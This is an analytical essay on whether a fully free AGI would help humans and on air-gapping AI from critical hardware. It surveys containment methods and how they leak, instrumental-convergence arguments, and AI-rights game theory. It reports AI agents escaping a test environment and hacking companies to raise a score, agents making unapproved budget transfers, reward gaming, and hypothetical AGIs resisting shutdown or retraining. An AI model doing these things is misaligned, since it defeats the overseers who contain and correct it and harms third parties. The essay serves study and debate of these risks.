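# Would a fully free artificial general intelligence be useful to humans, and should AI be air-gapped from critical hardware?

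## What a fully free AGI and an air gap are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. In the 2012 World of Weird Things post *why do we want to build a fully fledged a.g.i.?*, the technology blogger Greg Fish asked what a software designer would ask before designing an AGI, which is what people would gain from having one. He suggested that it might make a good companion, but nobody knows whether it would want to be one. It might also teach people how their own minds work, but what is true of an artificial neural network may not be true of a brain. He contrasted AGI with expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow problem, and with devices that join machines to the body, because people can measure the benefits of both in lives saved or work done faster. The benefits of an AGI seemed to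 him "very, very nebulous at best", and he ended by asking readers what he had missed.

People have since begun paying for general-purpose AI, which answers part of Fish's question but leaves the part about freedom open. One argument is that an AGI free to choose its own ends could spend large resources on projects it had poor reasons to start, and so might be of little use to people. The second half of the argument is that people should physically cut such systems off from networks and from the hardware that runs power, water and weapons. Both halves depend on terms that people use loosely, especially "free" and "air gap".

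### Three kinds of freedom

Freedom is different from ability. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of intelligence, generality, and autonomy, which he describes as independence of action. He wrote that the systems of early 2025 might be very capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous only within a limited scope. His definition makes every AGI autonomous, while the definition at the top of this section covers only ability and so allows for an AGI with no autonomy. People using these two definitions can therefore disagree about whether an AGI could be a mere tool without disagreeing about any actual machine.

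The term "autonomy" is still too broad. A fully free AGI, as meant here, would choose its own goals and control the resources to pursue them, and people could not overrule it. Everyday cases show that each of these properties can occur without the others.

A house cat chooses its own goals, such as sleeping or hunting. But it has no money or staff, and its owner can put it in a carrier and take it to the vet.

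A supermarket's reordering software commands resources, and may spend a great deal of money in a week on milk and bread. But managers set its purpose and can switch it off if it starts ordering too much.

If a car alarm goes off while the owner is abroad, the neighbours can't stop it without breaking into the car. The alarm is immune to correction, at least by them, even though it makes no choices and controls nothing beyond the car's battery.

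All three freedoms come in degrees, and a "fully free" AGI would have each to the greatest degree. An AI can have wide freedom in how it pursues a goal without being free to choose the goal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The law and policy site Just Security describes the same episode as the "dogged pursuit of a narrow evaluation task". The agents took enormous liberties in how they pursued that task, which is worrying, but they had not chosen it or decided to pursue a different one.

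An AGI could become immune to correction because people grant it that immunity or because it takes it for itself. Fish noticed that the builders of an AGI could always suspend and debug it, and that doing so to a being with a mind of its own raises an ethical problem. If such a being had a right to self-determination, its makers might have to refrain from interfering. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, acknowledge that people can easily interrupt today's software by cutting the power, but warn that an AGI which understood its situation could find ways to avoid that. This second possibility also suggests that the three freedoms may be hard to keep separate in practice, since under the thesis of instrumental convergence, very different goals would all give a system reason to gather resources and stay switched on.

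### What counts as useful

Here, a system is useful to the extent that it reliably helps people get what they want, such as health, company or a dry house, rather than what a machine has concluded they ought to want. Help is reliable if people can count on it, so one lucky success among many failures does not qualify. Fish's measures, lives saved and gains in efficiency, are two ways to check usefulness from outside.

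Being impressive is different from being useful. A thermostat is unimpressive but useful every winter. A machine that covered a desert with a flawless scale model of Paris would be astonishing, but it would use up the desert, the materials and the electricity. Breaking into two companies to raise a test score also takes great skill, but no one wanted it. Evidence of an AI system's capability therefore does not by itself answer Fish's question.

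The definition leaves several things open. People's ends conflict, so a system can be useful to its owner and harmful to everyone else, and anyone who claims it is useful "to humans" has to say which humans. People can also find a thing useful without having asked for it. An unrequested cure for a disease, for example, advances an end that the sick already have. So a free AGI could turn out to be very useful if the projects it chose happened to serve people, or if it came to care about their ends. The definition allows for this but doesn't guarantee it. Usefulness is also separate from whether an AGI would deserve freedom for its own sake. Fish thought that an ethics committee might have to approve the experiment, and someone could agree with him while thinking the resulting machine useless.

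### From sandbox to air gap

Containment is any arrangement meant to stop an AI system from affecting the world outside its assigned environment. Much of it consists of barriers between computers. Common barriers range from those enforced by software to those that require a person to carry data between computers by hand.

The lowest level of isolation is the sandbox, which uses software to restrict what a program can do. Just Security calls it "a virtual jail cell". Some sandboxes list the files and other resources that a program should use and block everything else. Others run a complete operating system inside another one, as a virtual machine, and limit what the inner system can do with the hardware. In either case, the computer may still be connected to a network. A program can do whatever the sandbox's rules allow, plus whatever a flaw in the sandbox software allows, and Babcock and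 colleagues noted in 2016 that people were still finding such flaws in the leading products. The word "sandbox" also has no fixed meaning in AI testing. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes five overlapping types, and the systems inside them may be able to act through software tools, networked devices or physical machinery. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that a model "ran in a sandbox" unless the restrictions are also described.

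A firewall is a gateway that restricts traffic between two networks. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several kinds. The basic kind forwards or drops each packet of data based on where it comes from and where it is going. A better kind also keeps track of earlier connections, and the newest can inspect the packets' contents. Operators who want a strict firewall give it a list of permitted addresses and have it refuse all others, but traffic can still flow both ways with every address on the list. For example, an AI system that may contact only a library of software packages can still send requests to that library. If the library's own computers have a weakness, the system could use them to reach addresses that aren't on the list. Anyone who gains control of the firewall can also change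 the list.

A data diode, or unidirectional gateway, is a link whose hardware can carry data from one network to another but, in NIST's words, "is physically unable to send any information at all back". No one can reprogram it to send data the other way. Most network software expects replies, so the device comes with programs that copy databases across and stand in for the machines on the far side. Power stations and factories often install one at the edge of the plant to send data out, so the office can read temperatures and pressures but no command can come in by that route.

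The direction of the link matters and is easy to get backwards. To protect a plant from an AI system on the internet, the link should carry data only out of the plant. To stop an AI system from acting on the internet, the link should carry data only into the system's computers, so that it can receive news and data but send nothing. If that link pointed outwards, the system could still send answers, code or instructions to the outside world, but would receive nothing back.

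The air gap, at the top, is the absence of any wired or wireless connection between a computer and outside networks. Standard definitions were slow to include wireless connections. One that security engineers often cite describes two systems that are not physically connected and between which data moves only by hand. In 2022 a working group on the security of web certificates discussed adding "or wirelessly" to it, in an exchange quoted by Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*. People can still carry data across an air gap, and TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes the usual method, copying it to a USB drive and walking it over. They can also act on what they read on the screen. A working computer also gives off faint radio signals, which Babcock and colleagues list among the channels that a container for an AGI would have to close.

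An older sense of "air gap" fits AI systems well. NIST's glossary defines a system's *logical perimeter* as extending to everyone who receives its output "without a reliable human review by an appropriate authority", and gives "air gap" as the common name for the place where that review happens. On this reading, human review matters more than the lack of a cable. Suppose an AI system runs on a computer with no network connection, and each evening a technician copies the code it writes, without reading it, into the program that controls a dam. The dam is inside the perimeter even though no cable connects it to the AI system.

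Stricter isolation generally makes an AGI harder to develop or less useful. Babcock and colleagues sort containment methods by how much trouble they cause. Light methods are about as much trouble as adopting a new software library, medium ones noticeably reduce performance or ease of development, and heavy ones severely hinder the system's development or usefulness. Their example of a heavy method is letting an AGI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. They also warn that isolation is only one part of containment. An air gap reduces the ways in and out, but it does not prevent a system from tampering with the records of its own tests, nor does it shut the system down when it misbehaves. They say a full container would also need protected logs, automatic tripwires and a way to restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.

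### Two proposals under one name

People who say that AI should be "air-gapped" may be proposing either of two things.

They may want to disconnect the computers the AI runs on. Babcock and colleagues used the word this way in 2016, for physically limiting the connections to an AGI's data centre. So did some 400 scientists in an open letter published in October 2026, which defines airgapping as "disconnecting from the internet" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*). This definition is looser than the engineers', since a data centre can be off the internet and still be connected to the company's other offices. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) summarises it a little more strictly, as isolation from external networks.

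They may instead want to disconnect critical hardware, the physical equipment whose failure or misuse endangers many people, from anything an AI system could reach. In that case the gap isolates the hardware, such as a water works, and the AI may stay online. The computers to be disconnected are operational technology, the controllers and other programmable devices that run physical machinery, as distinct from office and internet systems. NIST says that all critical infrastructures contain it. Anything an AI system could reach includes much more than the internet, such as the plant's office network, a contractor's laptop, or AI software that the plant's managers have installed.

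Keeping AI off the internet and keeping it away from critical hardware are separate proposals, and either can be in force without the other. An AI system that runs a water plant's pumps from a computer inside the plant, with no outside connection, meets the first but not the second. A chatbot that millions of people use online, in a country whose pumps have no network connection, meets the second but not the first. The proposals also require different people to act. An AI company can disconnect its own data centre, which protects every possible target from that company's systems but not from a competitor's. A water utility can disconnect its own controls, which keeps out human hackers and every company's AI but leaves banks, hospitals and email as exposed as before.

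Neither kind of gap limits an AGI's choice of goals, so a disconnected AGI could keep the goals it had before. A gap mainly takes away resources. It may also make correction easier, because a system that cannot copy itself elsewhere cannot keep running there after someone switches it off.

People who accept these distinctions can still disagree about three questions that evidence could help settle. The first is what AI agents do when they have latitude, and in particular whether they use it for the work people gave them. The second is how useful a system remains once it is isolated, since much of the work people want from AI involves looking things up, sending messages and operating other software. The third is whether an air gap would hold against a system that is good at finding flaws, and against the habits of the people who carry things across it.

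## The case that a free AGI would spend resources on its own projects

The argument that a free AGI would waste resources rests on two ideas about goals that AI theorists set out between 2007 and 2012. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence does not fix ends. A very capable system could have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake.
2. Resources such as money, electricity and computing power help with most ends, so most systems would try to acquire them.
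3. Skill at finding means does not guarantee care in choosing ends.
4. So a free AGI may take resources that people need and spend them on projects that few people would endorse.

The conclusion is only that a free AGI may waste resources on its own projects. Someone who accepts it could still want to build an AGI if the chance were small enough, which is why much of the dispute is about likelihood. The argument also works without the premise that the AGI would acquire more resources, because a fully free AGI commands some by definition and could waste those. That premise mainly affects how large the waste could grow.

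### Whether intelligence fixes ends

The first premise is usually called the orthogonality thesis, a name from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He argues that an agent with that skill could pursue almost any goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever.

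Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without a desire as well. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about ethics and still have no wish to act on it. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine could have another desire strong enough to override them, or it could be brilliant at planning without ever forming such beliefs. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple machine might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

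*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence can't be separated from values, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, and an organism's needs shape what it learns. The paper therefore calls the scenario of a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic. The history may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. An intelligence that comes with values can still have odd ones, as shown by the people who spend decades building cathedrals out of matchsticks, even though their intelligence came from the same evolutionary process as everyone else's.

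Training gives a better reason for doubt. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes that a machine trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could have wanted. He sets the point aside for the sake of argument, but it counts against treating a real system's goals as random. It doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is.

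The thesis also applies to an AGI that is free to choose its own ends. It has to pick its projects by some standard, such as what it finds interesting or beautiful, and that standard could be as strange as any goal.

### Why most ends call for resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them. In a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, which would help it pursue chess more effectively, and its goal gives it no reason to care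 whom it hurts in the process. Finally, it has a reason to protect the goal itself. In a later statement of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot resists an attempt to make it like checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they help with almost any goal in most situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. But more resources may not be worth pursuing for an agent that lacks the technology to gather or use them easily, and an agent that arrives late among equally strong rivals may find everything already taken. The thesis is strongest for an agent with no serious rivals and very easy ways to expand.

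### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the question by proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modeled an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process: a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns the most reward possible.

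Suppose a robot stands next to its own off switch. If it lets someone press the switch, it stays off permanently. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in the kitchen, the garage, the attic or the garden. Each of these five end states gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the robot aims only to maximize its long-run average reward. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the robot does best by staying on in four cases out of five, even though its rewards have nothing to do with survival as such.

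The theorem does not depend on random draws. Any five different rewards can be assigned to the five end states in 120 ways. In 24 of these the highest reward goes to being off, and in the other 96 it goes to a place that the robot can reach only by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds in many environments. If an agent can reach several end states, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour avoiding any given one as favour ending up there.

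They also define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to get whatever it might want from there on:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V\* is the total reward an optimal policy would collect from s onwards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the robot's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its power is 1/2 once it is off, the average of a single draw. If it stays on and can still choose among all four places, its power is 4/5, the average of the best of four draws.

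However, the route that gives an agent more power is not always the better choice, because keeping more options open can be a detour for most of the goals the agent might have. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a case in which one route gives the agent a power of 3/4 and another gives 2/3, yet the first is the best choice for only a third of those goals.

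Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies only to optimal policies in finite models, and that real AI systems are rarely optimal. Designers also try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. Most importantly here, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the argument against free AGI depends on a claim about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

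In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to using such counting to predict behaviour. A robot acts on the rewards it has, and the fact that most rearrangements of them would keep it switched on is a poor guide to what it will do. He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the robot can move between but never leave, and in which it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten states in the example above, the best of the fourteen end states would be in Dreamland five times out of seven, so by this counting most robots would end up there. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless. But perhaps they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another. In that case the number of end states is a poor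 guide to behaviour, and the four-in-five figure is much weaker evidence that a robot would keep itself switched on.

### Whether agents would go after resources

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. The premise about resources depends on a step from being useful to have to being worth pursuing, with no argument for that step.

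He then tests the second claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. Given any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

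Gallow finds that even with random desires, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep the desires she has, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. The last of these tendencies is the part of the robot example that still holds. In one of his cases, Sia can take today's prize and end the game or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes in all, today's is her favourite one time in five, so she waits four times in five.

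But having more choices is different from being safer or richer. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so the same bias makes her more likely to play. The bias towards leaving less to chance may even count against self-improvement, since Sia can't easily predict what a cleverer version of herself would choose. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) also dispute the idea that rational agents must protect their goals. They argue that an agent which abandons a goal does not thereby fail to serve it, because by then it no longer has that goal.

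Gallow does not find a tendency to acquire resources. That leaves the weaker premise that resources would be useful for most ends, though whether an agent would pursue them depends on what it wants, what it would have to give up and what else it could do. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic objection that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. He argues that existing accounts of promotion do not support the dangerous version of the thesis.

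*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis against these critics. Tarsney agrees that nobody can rank all of an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, so in many situations the thesis can't be used to predict what the agent will do. But it is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A fully free AGI would be closer to that position than today's systems, because nobody could overrule it.

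Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. But he is mainly arguing against the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The claim that a free AGI would be useless to humans requires much less. An AGI that used a tenth of a country's electricity for its own projects would be a very poor arrangement for humans, even if it never disempowered them.

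Experiments on current agents fit the weaker premise. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten AI models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent short of cloud-computing budget could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The agents took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that agents could finish the job only by taking the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

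The agents usually followed the rules, but broke them more often when the task could not succeed otherwise. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats instrumental convergence as a thesis that holds only under some conditions. The experiment is limited as evidence about free AGI because people set all the tasks, so it can't show how hard an agent would push for a project of its own.

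### Three kinds of poor reason

The third premise is that intelligence would not guarantee that an AGI with plenty of resources spends them well. According to *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), intelligence optimises within a given goal, so an agent can optimise perfectly without ever asking whether the goal deserves the effort. An AGI could end up with a bad project by mistaking a proxy for the goal, following its curiosity without considering the resources used, or keeping a commitment it never reviews.

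A proxy is something that normally goes along with a goal and is easier to measure. Omohundro's chess robot might keep a count of the games it has won. If its designers tell it to make that number as big as possible, it can add to the number without playing chess. He thought that designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world. This is hard to do, and Thorstad collects examples of designers who failed. One agent earned rewards for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and earned rewards for the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on its end and let it fall. A third learned to collect keys as well as open chests, and when there were plenty of keys, it ignored the chests.

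Thorstad thinks that such examples come from systems too simple to reveal much about advanced ones. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by a goal, but weaker evidence of how they will act, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into outside companies to raise a test score.

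Curiosity could lead a free AGI to spend resources on its own projects. Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information as the difference between how well an agent can expect to do with it and without it. As Bostrom notes, this is never negative in the standard model, since at worst the information changes nothing. But finding things out takes time and effort, and an agent that takes this into account will stop when the next fact isn't worth it. Some animals even give up part of their brain when they need it less, as the sea squirt larva does after attaching itself to a rock, by digesting it.

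An agent may disregard the resources it uses if it values knowledge above everything else, or if the loss falls on other people. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it checks that there are 32, then checks again in case it made a mistake. It keeps acquiring resources for further checks because each one makes success very slightly more certain and it has no other use for the resources. By its own standards it loses nothing, even though it is using electricity that people wanted.

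An agent can have good reason to adopt a commitment that nobody later reviews. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it to honour a deal. Gallow describes a case in which sticking to a plan leaves the agent better off. Sia wants only paperclips, and someone who can predict her choices perfectly gave her 100 yesterday if he foresaw that she would hand one back today. Before deciding, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing what he predicted. On the theory of choice that Gallow uses here, if Sia reconsiders at every step, she knows that she would keep the one paperclip after hearing the prediction. So she gives up the 90, hands back the one and ends up with 9. If she makes a plan and sticks to it, she hears the prediction, hands back the one anyway and ends up with 99.

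Designers, or the AGI itself, could therefore have good reasons to make its commitments hard to revisit. But this becomes a problem when circumstances change. An AGI that decided in March to build a telescope on a mountaintop might still be building it in September, after astronomers elsewhere had released better pictures of the same stars.

### What a month of a data centre costs

If an AGI devoted an entire data centre drawing 100 megawatts for 30 days to naming every grain of sand on Boracay, the project would use 72,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. That would supply 7,200 households for a year if each used 10,000 kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $7.2 million.

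The computing that the project displaces is worth more than the electricity it uses. Suppose that each processor needs two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The data centre then runs 50,000 processors, and the project uses 36 million processor-hours. If the owner could have rented these out for an illustrative $2 each, the project costs $72 million in lost rent. The rent already covers the electricity, so adding the two would count the power twice. At other prices the computing would still be worth more than the power, since nobody can stay in business by renting out processors for less than the cost of their electricity.

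The real loss depends on what the data centre would otherwise have done. If the processors would have stood idle, the project wastes only the electricity, but if they would have been analysing hospital scans, the harm may exceed the rent. The same 36 million processor-hours would have been worth the money if the AGI had used them to find a good drug.

A rich country could easily absorb the cost of one such project. A company that started it by mistake could cancel it after a day, at a cost of $2.4 million, but if a fully free AGI started it, only the AGI could cancel it. The losses would become serious if the AGI started more projects or got hold of more data centres, which is why the disputed premise about acquiring resources matters.

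### Whether it would see that the project was foolish

Whether an intelligent AGI would stop naming grains of sand depends on why it wants the names. If the project is a poor way of getting something else it wants, the AGI would probably notice and stop, because noticing such things is what Bostrom means by intelligence. But if it wants the names for their own sake, it may understand that people find the project foolish and not mind.

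Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except for those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and most people would probably agree. Yet the man could be excellent at planning. For example, he would book his dentist for a Tuesday and decline the anaesthetic to save money.

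The objector may answer that true intelligence includes good judgement about ends. *Architectural Wisdom* rejects one version of this view, that wisdom is simply intelligence with more computing power and better data. The physicist David Deutsch holds a related view, that a general intelligence can criticise its goals as well as its methods. But defining intelligence to include good judgement doesn't remove the danger, because a system that could out-plan everyone and run a data centre would be just as powerful even if it didn't meet the definition.

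The objection works better as a prediction about particular systems. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of opinions about what is worth doing, and an AGI built from them might come to share those opinions. Bostrom's theory allows for this. An agent can have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate, which would give it a reason to drop a project it recognised as callous. But more intelligence alone would not make it want to be compassionate.

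## The case that freedom makes an AGI more useful

Some people think an AGI would be more useful if it were free, because a mind that can only obey would have few new ideas, or because a machine that can own things and trade has less reason to fight. Others think people would owe an AGI its freedom whether or not it benefited them.

### Whether an obedient mind can be creative

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, argued in *Creative blocks* (2012) that the ability which sets human brains apart "cannot be specified" as other features of a program can. A programmer can say in advance what a correct tax calculation looks like. Nobody can do the same for a new scientific theory, because anyone who could describe it would already have it. Deutsch took the idea further in a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019). His argument runs roughly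 as follows:

1. Thinking means creating explanations, which people do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch takes this from the philosopher Karl Popper.
2. The aims of an inquiry are guesses too, and people revise them as they go.
3. A program that has to keep a given aim can't criticise that aim, so some ideas are closed to it.
4. A general intelligence must be able to consider any idea.
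5. So a program that can only obey is not a general intelligence.

Deutsch's main example is chess. He writes that since Alan Turing designed the first chess program in 1948, programmers have improved such programs by focusing them ever more narrowly on moves likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could decide halfway through to play the most interesting move instead, or give up and invent a new game. One reader replied to *Creative blocks* that creativity must still be some form of search. Deutsch agrees in his later essay, but says that this search has no predetermined objective. More recently, responding to a test for AGI proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, he said that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

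Deutsch also appeals to prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years people had brains capable of invention, yet nothing new appeared in a typical lifetime. He thinks their cultures suppressed novelty so thoroughly that nobody wanted to improve anything. If he is right, training an AGI to obey might make it similarly uncreative. But this is a guess about people who left no written records, and they may have invented little because there were so few of them. Deutsch replies that ancient Athens was inventive even though it was small as well.

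The argument confuses considering an idea with adopting it. A defence lawyer can work out the case against her client better than the prosecutor does and still try to get him acquitted. Step 4 requires an AGI to be able to consider dropping its goal, but not to be able to drop it.

People also invent things for ends that others have chosen. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a prize for a way to find longitude at sea, and John Harrison, a carpenter, spent decades inventing clocks that could do it. Salib and Goldstein note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that specialised AI systems already far exceed people at inventing new chemicals. These systems don't choose what the chemicals are for. Deutsch could fairly reply that a new molecule isn't an explanation, but Harrison had to understand why clocks lose time, and he managed to do so even though Parliament had chosen the problem.

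Deutsch's argument is stronger if he means that solving a problem often involves criticising how it was stated. Suppose a town asks an engineer to stop a river from flooding a road, and she says it would be cheaper to move the road. She has rejected the town's stated goal, and the town is better off. An AGI that couldn't do this would serve people poorly. But the engineer takes her proposal to the council, and the council decides. She needs to be free to criticise the council's goal, but not to replace it or spend the council's money herself.

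Freedom to choose goals matters most when nobody knows what to ask for. The mathematician G. H. Hardy was proud that number theory had no practical use, but people later built much of the encryption for online payments on it. A mathematician who worked only on request might never have studied it. Hardy had this freedom with limited resources, since his college gave him only a salary and rooms. People could similarly give an AGI a limited budget to pursue whatever interests it.

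Deutsch doesn't want an AGI to be above the law either. He thinks AGIs should have full human rights and that courts could fine those that commit crimes. An AGI couldn't easily escape a fine by copying itself, since it would have to share its possessions, including its hardware, with the copy. So his AGI would choose its own goals, but people could still overrule it. He expects most AGIs brought up in a decent society to turn out decent, as most children do. That assumes upbringing would shape a machine's goals as it shapes a child's, and the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to think it would. He also expects people to keep up with AGIs by using the same hardware to speed up their own thinking. If AGIs could think faster twenty years before people could, courts might find it hard to enforce fines against them.

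### How trade could prevent a war

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, make a case for freedom that doesn't depend on the AGI being creative or well brought up. They assume that its goals partly conflict with people's, that it can plan around what people will do, and that it might win or lose a fight with them.

Under today's law, the company that built this AGI owns it. If the AGI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AGI can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist, and people who foresee the resistance have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Switching the AGI off or retraining it counts as an attack. The AGI's payoff comes first in each cell, and the numbers are illustrative.

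| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AGI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AGI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AGI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

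One remedy would be a law against deleting the AGI or changing its goals, which would still let people put it to work. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under such a law, an AGI that obeys gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AGI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer using it to leaving it alone. But this result depends heavily on the numbers. The AGI must get more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people more than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack brings in only 3,999, the law fails. The AGI might also doubt that people would keep a law that costs them money.

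Trade increases the total that two sides can divide. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each have 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they trade honestly. If no court will enforce the deal, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, so neither side risks trading. If the victim can sue, a breach leaves both with 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain. An AGI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it would then use for its own goals. To make such a deal, it would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm it.

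The two sides can't rely on a contract never to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to hear the case. But they can keep trading. Each round gives each side 3, so after 1,667 rounds each has 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

This result holds only if the traders are very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of rounds needed before peace is worth more than attacking. But suppose each round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last. A trader can then expect only 1,000 rounds, worth 3,000 in total, and should attack. With these payoffs, peace is worth more only if the chance is below six in ten thousand.

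In the model, an attacker also loses everything it has earned from trade, because the payoff in the table replaces its running total. A real AGI would keep the computers it had bought, and they might help it win. Then only the trade it still expected, and not its past profits, would give it a reason to stay at peace.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with enough rounds, each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. If the AGI thinks people are equally likely to attack or to trade, attacking gives it 3,000 on average, so it prefers peace only if trade would give it more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 rounds. They suggest granting the rights early, while people could still easily dominate the AGI, because giving up something valuable is good evidence that people mean to keep the peace.

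*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a response to their work, notes that almost nobody else has formally modelled strategy between people and AGIs. Salib told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the model is very simple and that he hopes game theorists will test it (*44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2025).

### When people have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to answer the objection that trade protects people only while they have something the AGI wants. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AGI that wanted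 above all to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, so that it could use its chips to find more primes.

This works only if the AGI is short of something that people don't need. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy, and an AGI that is short of energy has reason to "let humans starve in the dark", in Salib and Goldstein's words.

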